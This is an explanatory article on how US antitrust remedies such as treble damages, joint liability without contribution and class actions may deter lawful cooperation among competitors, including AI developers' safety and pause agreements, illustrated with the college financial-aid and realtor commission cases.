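# Treble damages, class actions and joint liability as deterrents to cooperation among competitors, including AI safety agreements

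## What an antitrust defendant can owe, and why that might deter lawful cooperation

Antitrust law protects competition between businesses. The main federal statutes in the United States are the Sherman Act (1890), the Clayton Act (1914) and the Federal Trade Commission Act (1914). Most states also have antitrust laws, many of which follow the federal model, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). These laws cover mergers, monopolies and agreements among competitors. Some of those agreements are cartels, but competitors also agree to do joint research, set technical standards, warn one another of hazards, and occasionally hold back a product until it is safe.

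A firm that joins an unlawful agreement can be ordered to stop and can also owe damages. Private plaintiffs who win recover three times what they lost, and any one member of the group can have to pay for the harm that all of them did. This liability is meant to deter cartels. Whether it also deters lawful cooperation is an old dispute that now extends to AI developers. In 2024, Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced models, asked the US government for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the antitrust laws allow. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, took that request as a sign that fear of antitrust trouble could keep such companies from cooperating even where the fear has no good legal basis.

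### Agreements in restraint of trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (U.S. Code, *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*) outlaws "every contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Courts don't apply those words literally, because every contract restrains the people who sign it. They forbid only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

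Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain kinds of agreement without examining their effects or the reasons for them. Price fixing, bid rigging and market division fall under this rule, and bare limits on output ordinarily do too. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Felstead notes that courts judge most antitrust cases this way.

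Whether a court applies the per se rule or the rule of reason largely determines a defendant's chances. Under the per se rule, a plaintiff has to prove that the agreement existed and, to recover damages, the losses it caused. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff also has to prove harm to competition in some market, usually through economists, and the defendant can respond with evidence of benefits. Courts do not always apply the per se rule, even to output limits. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league cannot offer its product at all unless the teams agree on some restraints.

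A pacing agreement, in which AI developers agree to slow, delay or pause the development or release of models, looks like a limit on output, though how much depends on its design. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme of coordinated pausing. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, and then the others do, until they have dealt with the danger. They described four versions, and Felstead compares the legal risk of each. If each developer pauses on its own judgment, under public pressure but with no promise to anyone, there is no agreement and section 1 does not apply, but no developer is bound to pause. A contract among the developers to pause together carries a considerable risk of per se condemnation. If each developer contracts separately with a common auditor, whose finding against one obliges the others to stop, the group has a respectable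 argument for the rule of reason, though one firm's failed test still suppresses another firm's output. A pause that a statute requires is safe.

### Why safety is a weak defence

AI developers sued for agreeing to a pause would want to argue that continuing development was dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) would make that argument hard to win. The society's code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to give clients price information that would let them compare engineers before choosing one. The federal government sued in 1972 to end the ban. The society argued in its defence that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners, and that awarding work to the lowest bidder would endanger public health and safety.

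The trial court made no finding on whether competition had in fact led to bad engineering, and the Supreme Court held that it did not need to. According to the Court, the rule of reason is a test of whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and a defendant cannot use it to argue that competition itself does harm. Congress had already decided, by passing the Sherman Act, that competition improves goods and services, including their safety. The Court called a defence resting on the opposite view "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It also refused to make an exception for dangerous products, observing that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all kill people and that such an exception would amount to repealing the statute. In the Court's view, an industry that believes it needs different treatment should take its case to Congress, which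 had by then granted exemptions to farm cooperatives, insurers and others.

So a safety argument can fail even if it is true. Parties to a well-founded safety agreement are in the same position as parties to a bogus one unless they can explain what they did in terms of competition.

A single firm may still refuse to compete on price, or to release a product, for any reason it likes. The Court also mentioned with apparent approval decisions upholding marketing restraints that protect the public from an unsafe product, if they have no anticompetitive effect and are reasonably ancillary to that purpose. Two justices, Blackmun and Rehnquist, agreed with the result but thought the majority had gone too far in suggesting that a professional body could never adopt an ethical rule whose overall effect was anticompetitive. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds that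 a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause in AI development, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. This argument is plausible but weak. A collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, so the argument has to rest on the scale of the danger, which the 1978 opinion gives courts no way to weigh.

In this case, the government sued for an injunction, an order to stop, and nobody asked for damages. The safety defence failed on the substance of the law alone, so Congress could not revive it by changing the rules on damages.

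### Who can act, and for what

A firm can face criminal penalties as well as damages. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Statutes*, a chapter of its manual for federal prosecutors, puts the maximum prison sentence at 10 years. The maximum fine is the greatest of three sums: twice the gain from the crime, twice the victims' loss, or $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual. The department generally brings criminal charges under section 1 only for per se offences, and the FTC describes the typical target as an intentional and clear violation, such as price fixing. Developers who announced a safety agreement publicly, and perhaps showed it to the department first, would be unlikely to face criminal charges, but even a small risk of prison would worry their executives.

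The civil side has many more plaintiffs.

| Who acts | What they can obtain |
|---|---|
| Department of Justice | A court order ending the agreement; three times the loss where the federal government was itself injured |
| FTC | An order to stop, under its own statute; no treble damages |
| State attorneys general | Three times their residents' losses, plus attorney's fees; court orders; whatever the state's own antitrust law adds |
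| Direct purchasers | Three times their loss, plus attorney's fees; a court order |
| Indirect purchasers, who bought through a middleman | A court order under federal law; damages under the laws of many states |
| Rivals | Three times their loss, plus attorney's fees, if the agreement hurt them by reducing competition; a court order |

The federal government's claim to treble damages comes from the U.S. Code's *Suits by United States; amount of recovery; prejudgment interest*. When a state sues on behalf of its residents (a *parens patriae* suit), the U.S. Code requires the court to exclude businesses' losses and any amount that duplicates an award already made for the same injury, so the state's claim is not simply added to a consumer class action. The federal limit on claims by indirect purchasers comes from the Supreme Court's 1977 *Illinois Brick* decision. Many states rejected that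 limit in their own laws, so one overcharge can still produce a federal claim by the distributor and a state claim by the distributor's customer.

Every private plaintiff seeking damages must show antitrust injury, meaning a loss that flows from reduced competition. A rival outside a pacing agreement would normally have no such loss, because it gains when its competitors hold back. It would have a claim if, for example, the members had shut it out of a testing scheme that customers insisted on.

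A settlement with one of these parties does not bind all the others. Federal agencies can say in advance that they won't act, but that promise covers only the agencies themselves. Private parties bring most antitrust suits, according to an FTC statement that Felstead quotes.

### The parts of private exposure

Section 4 of the Clayton Act (U.S. Code, *Suits by persons injured*, 2024) entitles anyone whose business or property an antitrust violation has injured to "threefold the damages by him sustained" and the cost of the suit. Several other rules, some from the courts and some from Congress, increase what a defendant can owe.

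- Treble damages are automatic. Once a plaintiff has proved a loss, the court triples it, whether the defendants acted in secret or in good faith on a lawyer's advice.
- Attorneys' fees run one way. A losing defendant pays the plaintiff's reasonable fees, while a defendant that wins bears its own.
- Joint and several liability lets the plaintiff collect the whole group's damages from any one member, whatever that member's share of the market.
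- Federal antitrust law gives no right of contribution, so the member that pays cannot recover a share from the others.
- A class action joins many people with similar claims in one suit, once a court certifies the class. A subscriber who lost $40 would never sue alone; ten million such subscribers have $400 million in damages before tripling.
- Discovery is the stage before trial at which each side must hand over documents and give testimony. A large company has far more to hand over than a consumer does, so the cost falls mostly on one side.

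An antitrust defendant who pays the damages has no right to contribution, meaning it cannot make the other defendants pay a share. The U.S. Supreme Court set this rule in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981). The Court noted that the common law had given wrongdoers no such right against each other. According to *Antitrust—No Judicially Creatable Right of Contribution Among Antitrust Defendants* (Jones, 1982), it then held that neither the antitrust statutes nor federal common law allowed judges to create one. The rule also changes the bargaining when several defendants can settle one after another.

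Under section 4, a court may add simple interest on the loss only from the date the plaintiff served its complaint, and only if it finds this just, looking mainly at whether either side delayed the case. After a long violation and a slow lawsuit, treble damages are therefore worth less than three times the loss once the delay is counted. Since 1982, section 4 has also limited foreign governments, with some exceptions, to recovering their actual loss, a restriction known as detrebling. A commission set up by Congress considered in 2007 whether trebling deters too much, and recommended keeping it.

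### What joining costs, and what it brings in

These rules combine into a rough expression for what a firm should expect to pay if it joins an agreement:

p[c + s·S + w(3D + F − R)]

Here p is the chance that someone sues. If someone does, the firm spends c on its defence. With chance s it settles for an amount S. With chance w it loses at trial and can owe 3D + F − R, where D is the whole group's damages before trebling, F is the plaintiffs' fees, and R is what the other members have already paid. With the remaining chance, 1 − s − w, the case is dismissed or the firm wins, but it doesn't recover c.

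D measures the harm done by all the participants, so a company with 3 percent of the market that joins an agreement with four much larger companies takes on their exposure as well as its own. Its gain from the agreement does not grow in the same way. The company should join only if that gain exceeds the expected cost, and when the agreement's benefit is preventing harm to third parties, the company captures little of it.

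Suppose that five AI developers consider agreeing to hold back one risky capability until it passes a shared test. Their lawyers think the agreement is probably lawful. The public would gain $500 million from the reduced risk, and each developer would gain $20 million from fewer accidents and a better reputation. The chance of a lawsuit is 25 percent, and defending one costs $30 million. If sued, a developer has a 40 percent chance of settling, for $60 million, and a 5 percent chance of losing at trial. If it lost, the group's damages before trebling would be $1 billion, the plaintiffs' legal fees would be $50 million, and the other four developers would already have settled for $60 million each, or $240 million in total.

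A loss at trial then costs $3,000 million + $50 million − $240 million, or $2,810 million. Five percent of that is $140.5 million. Adding $24 million for the chance of settlement and $30 million for defence gives $194.5 million, and a quarter of this is about $48.6 million. This expected cost exceeds the developer's $20 million gain, so it stays out, even though it would win eleven of every twelve suits that reach a decision.

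Even a defendant with such a good case has reason to settle. On the same numbers, a one-in-twelve chance of a $2,810 million judgment has an expected cost of about $234 million, nearly four times the cost of a $60 million settlement.

Changing the terms one at a time shows which of them accounts for the result. The settlement figure stays fixed for simplicity, though in practice it would fall along with the exposure at trial.

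| Change to the example | Expected cost if probably lawful (w = 5%, s = 40%) | Expected cost if probably unlawful (w = 30%, s = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $48.6 million | $227.3 million |
| Actual loss only, no tripling | $23.6 million | $77.3 million |
| Each developer owes only its own fifth of the trebled total | $21.1 million | $62.3 million |
| Both changes | $16.1 million | $32.3 million |

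For the probably lawful agreement, neither reform alone quite brings the cost below $20 million, but the two together do. For the probably unlawful agreement, nothing in the table does, and the developer would be right to stay out for a reason that has little to do with trebling. Defence and settlement costs account for $13.5 million in every row of the first column, and changing the damages multiplier would not reduce the lawyers' bills.

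These figures are invented, and a reader can get the opposite result by choosing a smaller p or D. D is especially doubtful because buyers complaining of a pause would have to show what they would have received, and at what price, if the developers had raced on. That is much harder to calculate than an overcharge on concrete. It is also uncertain how often anyone would sue, though one consumer class action over the slowing of AI development, *Buist v. Anthropic*, has been filed. But the expression also understates the deterrent in some ways, because it leaves out criminal penalties, injunctions, state-law claims and the time of senior staff, and treats the firm as indifferent to risk. A young company might reasonably refuse a 1.25 percent chance of a judgment that would ruin it, however small the expected loss.

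The assumption that members gain little privately will not hold for every agreement. A pact to slow down would save each developer a great deal in computing costs and protect the leaders from being overtaken. Such large private gains are why promises among rivals to hold back are suspect under antitrust law. When members gain that much, the expected cost may not deter them. Exposure to damages should weigh most on agreements whose benefits go to outsiders. These agreements also tend to be public, with written terms and some means of verification, so they leave more evidence and have a higher p than a secret cartel.

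### Felstead's claim about the chill

Nicholas Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, made the most direct case for a deterrent effect in June 2026. He was responding to an Anthropic essay that said the company would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead argued that the immediate question for a developer's chief lawyer is whether the company wants years of litigation, with treble damages, follow-on class actions and state attorneys general who could sue even if federal enforcers held back. He argued that this prospect discourages cooperation "regardless of whether some safety-based collaborations, on balance, could survive antitrust scrutiny."

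The expression above supports this reasoning, since the example still comes out against joining with w at 5 percent. But this is an argument from incentives, and the article names no developer whose lawyers turned down a lawful project because of what a suit could cost. Most of its legal discussion concerns the possibility that a court would condemn a pause as per se unlawful, in which case a lawyer would be right to advise against it.

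In an earlier paper, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, published in March, Felstead (2026) attributed the fear instead to the legal, financial and reputational costs of action by regulators, and to uncertainty about which collaborations are lawful. He cited the two federal agencies' guidelines of 2000, since withdrawn, which said that a mere perception of antitrust hostility "may deter the development of procompetitive collaborations". He also suggested that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they may have kept to publicly released models out of fear of regulators. That is possible, but companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for not showing a rival what they are about to sell, and the exercise did go ahead without any special legal protection.

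Companies may avoid lawful cooperation because they are unsure what the law allows, as well as because they fear the damages. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) studied fourteen kinds of cooperation among AI companies under European Union law and concluded that legal uncertainty alone could dissuade companies from taking part. EU law rules out multiple damages and lets one infringer recover a contribution from the others, so if lawyers there would still hesitate, trebling and the lack of contribution cannot be the only deterrents. Liability in Europe can still be large. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, and Hua and Belfield warned that private claims can far exceed the fine. Their example was a British claim against Mastercard, then pending, for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers, which followed a decision that had imposed no fine.

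### Three explanations and what each predicts

There are at least three possible explanations when competitors fail to cooperate on something useful. The remedies explanation is that firms avoid lawful cooperation because of what a lawsuit could cost them, even where they would probably win. In the expression, w is small and everything it multiplies is huge. The substantive explanation is that firms avoid cooperation because the law forbids it, or may well do so. In that case w is large, and the agreement would be a bad idea even at single damages.

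The last explanation is that antitrust has little to do with it. Firms may distrust each other, expect to win the race, or want no part of the project. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead himself says this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow, which would be true even without antitrust law.

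Each explanation leads one to expect something different when circumstances change.

| What happens | If remedies deter | If the substantive law deters | If something else deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress limits damages to actual loss and leaves the legal test alone | More firms cooperate | Little change | Little change |
| A federal agency announces that it considers the conduct lawful | Little change, since private plaintiffs and states can still sue | More firms cooperate | Little change |
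| Someone files a weak suit | Members settle or leave before any ruling | Members confident of their legal position stay and fight | Members leave if they already wanted to |
| Only the government can sue, and only for an order to stop | Firms go ahead | Firms still avoid doubtful agreements | The legal position makes no difference |
| Congress grants complete immunity | More firms cooperate | More firms cooperate | Still no agreement |

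These factors will be harder to separate in real cases. A company's expected loss depends on both its chance of losing and the size of the damages, so an unclear rule deters more when damages are tripled. A company may also be weighing both while disliking its rivals. The most useful cases are those in which one factor changed while the others stayed roughly the same. Firms' statements deserve less weight than their conduct, because citing legal advice is a polite way to decline an invitation, and a company that never meant to slow down has good reason to blame the Sherman Act.

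## Joint liability without contribution: the college financial aid group and the realtors' verdict

The rule against contribution comes from a dispute over concrete in New Orleans. In 1975 a construction company, Wilson P. Abraham, sued one of its suppliers, Texas Industries, for conspiring with other producers to raise prices. The complaint did not name the other producers. Texas Industries learned during discovery which three companies Abraham meant, and asked the court to make them pay a share of the damages if it lost. The request had some basis, since a grand jury had indicted all four companies or their predecessors for price fixing in 1973, and every defendant had pleaded no contest. But the trial court dismissed the claim against the three, and an appeals court and then, in 1981, a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal. Because Abraham had sued only Texas Industries, it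 alone faced trebled damages for the whole group.

The Court denied Texas Industries a right to contribution, although 39 states had by then adopted it in some form for people who jointly cause an injury. The Court reasoned that Congress had written the antitrust remedies in detail and in ninety years had never added contribution to them, and that its choice of treble damages showed that it wanted to punish violators, not ease their burden. Congress expected judges to work out case by case which restraints of trade are unlawful, but the Court found no sign that Congress had given them the same freedom over remedies.

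The justices did not decide whether contribution would be good policy. Supporters argued that it would make more of the wrongdoers pay and give a lone defendant a reason to produce evidence against the rest. Opponents thought that a small chance of paying for everyone would deter more strongly, and compared joining a conspiracy to Russian roulette. The Court also acknowledged that severe penalties might "chill wholly legitimate business agreements". It left the policy question to Congress, along with how to divide the damages (by market share, by profit, by each firm's role, or equally) and how to treat defendants who had already settled. Congress has not acted, despite later proposals for contribution and claim reduction.

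Judge Morgan of the appeals court, in *Wilson P. Abraham Construction Corp. v. Texas Industries, Inc.*, agreed that deliberate violators should have no right to contribution but would have allowed it for unintentional ones. That distinction would have helped firms that cooperate openly and learn only at trial that they have broken the law.

### What the last defendant owes

A court trebles the damages and then deducts earlier settlements, as the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit did in *Flintkote v. Lysfjord* (1957).

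Suppose four firms of equal size cause $500 million of harm, which makes the trebled damages $1,500 million. If three of the firms settle for $50 million each, the court subtracts $150 million and the last firm owes $1,350 million, although its own share of the harm is only $125 million. If the court subtracted the settlements before trebling, the last firm would owe $1,050 million. Courts avoid that method because each dollar of settlement would reduce the award at trial by three dollars, and few plaintiffs would settle on those terms.

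A firm's exposure therefore grows as other defendants leave the case. The next table assumes that the plaintiffs have a 10 percent chance of winning and that the remaining firms would split the judgment equally, though the plaintiffs don't have to allow an equal split.

| Firms still in the case | Owed if the plaintiffs win | Equal share per firm | Expected cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | $1,500 million | $375 million | $37.5 million |
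| Three | $1,450 million | $483 million | $48.3 million |
| Two | $1,400 million | $700 million | $70 million |
| One | $1,350 million | $1,350 million | $135 million |

No defendant should pay $50 million to settle while all four remain, but once two have settled, each of the other two should. A firm that expects its co-defendants to settle therefore has a reason to settle before them, even if it would have fought the case alongside them had they stayed. The plaintiffs can start the rush by offering the first firm a discount, say a settlement of $30 million. If they go on to win, the discount costs them nothing, because the remaining defendants owe whatever the first one did not pay. It leaves them with less money only if they lose the case or the last defendant cannot pay.

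Defendants can create by contract much of the right to contribution that the Court declined to give them. In a judgment-sharing agreement, usually signed after a suit has begun, they fix the percentage of any judgment that each will bear, often according to market share. A member that pays more than its percentage can recover the excess from the others. This would be of little use if members could avoid their shares by settling for a small sum, so a typical agreement also requires a settling member to get the plaintiffs to promise to reduce any later judgment by its full percentage. A member that settles without this promise stays liable to the other members.

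In the example, for the first firm to settle, the plaintiffs would have to give up a quarter of the trebled total, or $375 million. Plaintiffs with a 10 percent chance of winning should value that quarter at $37.5 million and would accept $50 million for it. With an even chance, they should ask for nearly $190 million. The price of a settlement then depends on the strength of the case, and the remaining firms owe no more than they did before.

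Courts have generally accepted these agreements, but firms don't always manage to sign one. Each firm has to accept a percentage of any damages while denying that it did anything wrong, and a firm that plans to settle first gains nothing by signing. Competitors could in principle write the percentages into their cooperation agreement at the start, but a safety agreement with a clause dividing up antitrust damages would look bad to a jury.

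### The 568 Presidents Group

American universities charge many students less than the full price, depending on what each family can afford, so the formula for judging this has a large effect on the price. If two universities use the same formula and it sets a family's contribution at $20,000, neither has to worry that the other will ask for less.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2022) recounts that the department sued a group of elite colleges for coordinating aid in this way. All of them except the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) quickly agreed to stop, and MIT settled after a trial and an appeal. Congress then permitted part of the practice, first temporarily in 1992 and later through section 568 of the Improving America's Schools Act of 1994. The universities that relied on this exemption called themselves the 568 Presidents Group.

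Section 568 allowed universities to agree on common principles for assessing need, as long as their financial aid officers could still use their own judgment about individual applicants. It did not let them agree on the award to a particular student. The exemption applied only to institutions at which "all students admitted are admitted on a need-blind basis", meaning without regard to the finances of the student or the family.

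In January 2022, former students brought a class action against 17 universities that had belonged to the group. They alleged that the common formula had reduced financial aid for about twenty years, and that the exemption did not apply because some members had considered applicants' family wealth, for example when admitting students from waiting lists. The universities replied that their admissions were need-blind, and that a need-blind university should keep the exemption unless it actually knew that another member was not need-blind.

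The U.S. Department of Justice opposed the second argument. It argued that courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly and that this one protected agreements, not individual universities, so an agreement that included even one member that was not need-blind had no protection. The department compared the exemption to the one for farmers' cooperatives, which the Supreme Court held in 1978 is lost if even one member is not a farmer. A court had also ruled that mushroom growers could not keep that exemption by showing that they had acted in good faith. When the universities warned that this reading would deter desirable collaboration, the department told them to take the point to Congress and noted that farmers still used their exemption. It added that a defence based on ignorance would discourage universities from being open with one another about their admissions.

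Matthew Kennelly, the federal judge in Chicago who is hearing the case, took the same view in August 2022. He ruled that if the students could plausibly allege that one university had not been need-blind, they had plausibly alleged that the exemption protected none of the universities. In January 2026 he declined to decide the case without a trial. He found evidence that some of the universities had not been need-blind, so whether the exemption applied was a disputed question of fact, according to LCW's *Court Allows Claims Challenging Universities Coordinated Financial Aid Methodology to Move Forward*. Law360's *Henry et al v. Brown University et al* (2026) records that the universities could not appeal that ruling before the trial either.

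A university in this group could therefore lose its protection because of a decision at any of sixteen other admissions offices, however good its own intentions. Whether the group met the condition was a disputed question of fact, so the exemption could not spare anyone the years of litigation before a trial. In Bloomberg Law's *Higher Ed Sector Must Adapt as Antitrust Scrutiny Intensifies* (2025), a lawyer for the University of Pennsylvania called the exemption "somewhat illusory" because universities had spent years defending practices that it expressly permitted.

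He was writing as counsel for a defendant, and his complaint assumes that the members met the condition. If some members did favour rich applicants, Congress never authorised what the group did. The members could have protected themselves better by auditing each other's admissions or expelling any university that would not open its records. A similar exemption for AI developers, conditional on every participant following a safety standard, would also leave compliant firms exposed to another firm's breach unless it protected each compliant firm separately or let an agency certify compliance in advance.

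The group's history gives only limited support to the idea that these remedies deter cooperation. Joint liability did not stop universities from joining while they believed that the exemption covered them. The exemption expired in September 2022, eight months after the students sued, and the group broke up that autumn. This timing suggests that losing legal permission mattered more than the lawsuit alone, though with a suit pending, the group may have been waiting for a convenient moment to dissolve. Some universities had stayed out or left because, according to the complaint, they wanted to offer more generous aid than the common formula allowed.

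### How the universities settled

Twelve of the 17 universities have settled, for about $319 million in total. The amounts below are from BestColleges' *3 More Colleges Settle in ‘568 Cartel’ Price-Fixing Case*, except the last two, which are from WHYY's *2 more universities to pay $35.2M to settle allegations*. The membership periods are the students' claims, as set out in Kennelly's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026).

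| University | Settlement | Amount | Membership claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | April 2023 | $13.5 million | 2003–2014 |
| Emory | By January 2024 | $18.5 million | 2004–2023 |
| Yale | By January 2024 | $18.5 million | 2003–2007, 2018–2023 |
| Brown | By January 2024 | $19.5 million | 2004–2023 |
| Columbia | By January 2024 | $24 million | 2003–2023 |
| Duke | By January 2024 | $24 million | 2003–2023 |
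| Dartmouth | February 2024 | $33.75 million | 2004–2023 |
| Rice | February 2024 | $33.75 million | 2003–2023 |
| Northwestern | February 2024 | $43.5 million | 2003–2023 |
| Vanderbilt | February 2024 | $55 million | 2003–2020 |
| Caltech | Approved 2025 | $16.7 million | 2020–2023 |
| Johns Hopkins | Approved 2025 | $18.5 million | 2022–2023 |

The students' lawyers deliberately asked for more with each successive settlement, according to court papers described by BestColleges. Universities alleged to have belonged to the group for the same period paid very different amounts depending on when they settled. Brown paid $19.5 million, and Dartmouth, which settled later, paid $33.75 million. Rice, which has fewer students than Columbia or Duke, paid about 40 percent more than either.

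The order isn't perfect. Vanderbilt announced in November 2023, before most of the others, that it would settle, but its terms became public only the following February. Caltech and Johns Hopkins paid less than the universities just before them, but they had been members only briefly. Johns Hopkins paid a great deal for its length of membership, since the students claim it was a member for less than a year and it paid as much as Emory did for nineteen years.

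All the universities denied wrongdoing, according to Claims Journal's *US Universities Settle Financial-Aid Antitrust Lawsuit For $166 Mln* (2024). Vanderbilt told its student newspaper, The Vanderbilt Hustler, that the claims had no merit and that it was settling to protect the privacy of students and their families and to focus on education. Defendants usually explain settlements this way, so the statement is weak evidence about why Vanderbilt paid. The rising settlement amounts are better evidence that joint liability played a role, because between January and February 2024 the number of co-defendants left to share a judgment fell while the students' allegations against each university stayed the same.

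### Certification and the five that held out

Five universities have not settled: Cornell, Georgetown, MIT, Notre Dame and Pennsylvania. Until June 2026 they formally faced claims from a handful of former students. Then Kennelly certified a class of more than 220,000 people, and the universities' potential liability rose from $100,000 to at least $1.7 billion, according to court filings that Higher Ed Dive reported.

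The $1.7 billion appears to follow from the rules on trebling and deduction. The students' economist puts their loss at $685 million, according to Berger Montague (2026), one of the firms representing them. Three times that is $2,055 million, which matches the universities' warning, in The Law Reporters' *US Appeals Court Asked to Block Class Action*, that damages could exceed $2 billion. Subtracting the $319 million already paid leaves about $1,736 million. The $685 million loss is roughly $3,000 per student.

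A class action makes losses of that size worth suing over. It also puts pressure on a defendant that has done nothing wrong, because certification does not depend on how strong the claim is. Kennelly quoted an earlier decision in which the appeals court said that judges may certify classes "fated to lose as well as classes that are sure to win". In *In re Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (1995), a case about contaminated blood products, the manufacturers had won twelve of the first thirteen individual trials, but a single class trial could have bankrupted them. Judge Richard Posner of the same appeals court thought that they might settle simply to avoid that risk, and the court cancelled the certification.

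Federal courts have since become stricter. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a class of about two million cable subscribers in the Philadelphia area. Their expert had used a model to estimate damages of $875 million from four kinds of misconduct combined. The trial judge had accepted only one of them as a basis for the class action, and the model could not isolate its effects. Plaintiffs must now show that their model measures only the harm caused by the violation they intend to prove. Since 1998, defendants have also been able to ask an appeals court to review certification before trial.

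Both protections matter in the universities' case. Kennelly found that the students' model passed the *Comcast* test. The universities object that it counts some students who paid no tuition as overcharged, and that its estimates for individual students swing implausibly from year to year. On 24 August 2026 the appeals court agreed to consider one question, whether Kennelly had analysed the expert evidence adequately. Two days later he postponed the trial, according to Law360's *Ill. Aid-Fixing Trial Delayed As 7th Circ. Review Proceeds*. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Litigation drags on in $2 billion price-fixing lawsuit against Penn* (2026) had reported that it would start at the beginning of November. If the appeals court rejects the model, most of the $1.7 billion could disappear. Otherwise, the five universities will go to trial more than four years after the suit began.

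They also have a better legal position than the size of the claim suggests. In January Kennelly ruled that the per se rule does not apply, because the alleged conspiracy did not fix prices directly. The students must therefore prove, under the rule of reason, that the formula harmed competition.

So far, the five universities have not behaved as the remedies explanation predicts. According to *Order on Motion for Class Certification* (Kennelly, 2026), the students' lawyers want more from each of them than earlier defendants paid, and the five refuse to pay anything close to the earlier amounts. Suppose each could settle for $60 million. If they lost and split the judgment equally, each would owe about $347 million, so on expected cost alone, refusing makes sense only if they think their chance of losing is below about 17 percent. If four settled at that price and the fifth lost, it would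 owe nearly $1.5 billion, so refusing would make sense only if it thought its chance of losing was below 4 percent.

The five may believe that they will win, or expect an appeals court to reverse the class certification. A judgment-sharing agreement would also explain their confidence, and defendants usually keep such agreements private. The five have large endowments and expensive lawyers, and a smaller organisation might not be able to take the same risk.

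### Burnett v. National Association of Realtors

A settlement leaves open whether the defendant broke the law, but in *Burnett v. National Association of Realtors* a jury decided that question before most of the money was paid. Home sellers in Missouri had sued four large brokerage companies and the association, which is the main trade body for American estate agents. The association's rules required an agent who listed a home in a shared database of properties for sale to offer a commission to the buyer's agent. The sellers argued that this rule forced them to pay the buyer's agent and kept commissions high.

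Two of the companies settled shortly before the trial. On 31 October 2023 the jury found that the three remaining defendants had conspired, and put the sellers' losses at about $1.785 billion. Trebling raised that to about $5.36 billion, and each defendant was liable for the full amount. All three settled within six months.

| Defendant | Settlement | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere Real Estate | September 2023, before trial | $83.5 million |
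| RE/MAX | September 2023, before trial | $55 million |
| Keller Williams | February 2024 | $70 million |
| National Association of Realtors | March 2024 | $418 million |
| HomeServices of America | April 2024 | $250 million |

The three defendants that lost at trial agreed to pay a total of $738 million. That is less than half of the untrebled verdict, and about 14 percent of what they would have owed after trebling and deducting the earlier settlements. The discount was even larger than these figures suggest, because the settlements covered claims by sellers across the country, while the verdict covered only sales in and around Missouri. The sellers probably accepted so little because none of the three could readily pay $5 billion and because an appeal might have overturned the verdict. Lawyers who warn a client about trebled joint liability are describing the worst outcome the law allows,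 and in this case even the defendants that lost at trial agreed to pay far less.

Defendants that waited until after the trial to settle did not always pay more. HomeServices paid three times as much as Anywhere, another very large brokerage company, which had settled before the trial. Keller Williams also lost at trial but paid less than Anywhere.

The verdict supports the reply that large antitrust settlements may reflect real violations, since these defendants settled after a jury had found against them. But the jury decided the case under the per se rule, so it never weighed the possible benefits of the commission rule, such as giving agents a reason to show buyers one another's listings. The defendants wanted a higher court to hold that the rule of reason should have applied. To stop the sellers from collecting during an appeal, they would normally have had to post a bond or other security,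 and they would have owed billions if they lost. They settled instead, and the association agreed to drop its rule. The size of the damages thus helped keep a disputed point of law from reaching an appeals court, and other trade bodies that would have liked an answer still don't have one.

*Burnett* offers less evidence about whether treble damages and joint liability discourage firms from cooperating in the first place. The association had published its rule and kept it since the 1990s, while the same remedies were in force. If the jury was right, the rule was worth a great deal to the agents who followed it, which gave them a reason to risk liability.

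## The 2007 review that kept treble damages

In 2002 Congress created the Antitrust Modernization Commission, a temporary body of twelve members, most of them antitrust lawyers, to examine whether the antitrust laws needed changing. Among other things, the Commission considered whether courts should keep trebling damages in every private lawsuit, and whether defendants should have some protection from paying for what others had done. This required judging whether the existing rules discouraged lawful business, and the Commission asked people who had spent decades bringing, defending and deciding antitrust cases whether they did.

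### The economics of a multiplier

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge and former law professor, explained the standard theory of penalties at a hearing in July 2005 (Antitrust Modernization Commission, *Public Hearing*, 2005). Under that theory, the penalty equals the harm a violation does to other people divided by the chance that someone will detect and prove it. Easterbrook credited the rule to the economist William Landes, who had built on Gary Becker's work on crime.

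If a violation does harm H and the chance that victims discover and prove it is q, the penalty should be H/q, so that a violator expects to pay q × H/q = H. If a cartel does $100 million of harm and victims discover and prove one such cartel in three, its members should owe $300 million. If victims discover and prove only one in ten, the members should owe $1 billion. If everyone knows about the agreement and a court is sure to condemn it, $100 million is enough.

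The theory also gives a reason not to set damages higher. Suppose a public joint venture would save its members $150 million and cost their customers $100 million. If the members expect to pay $100 million in damages, they will go ahead and the venture will do more good than harm, but they will drop it if they expect to pay $300 million.

Even the right multiplier would not fix the problem for agreements whose benefits go to outsiders, because damages measure only what buyers lost. If an agreement costs buyers $100 million, saves its members $20 million and spares the public $400 million in accidents, single damages are enough to deter it.

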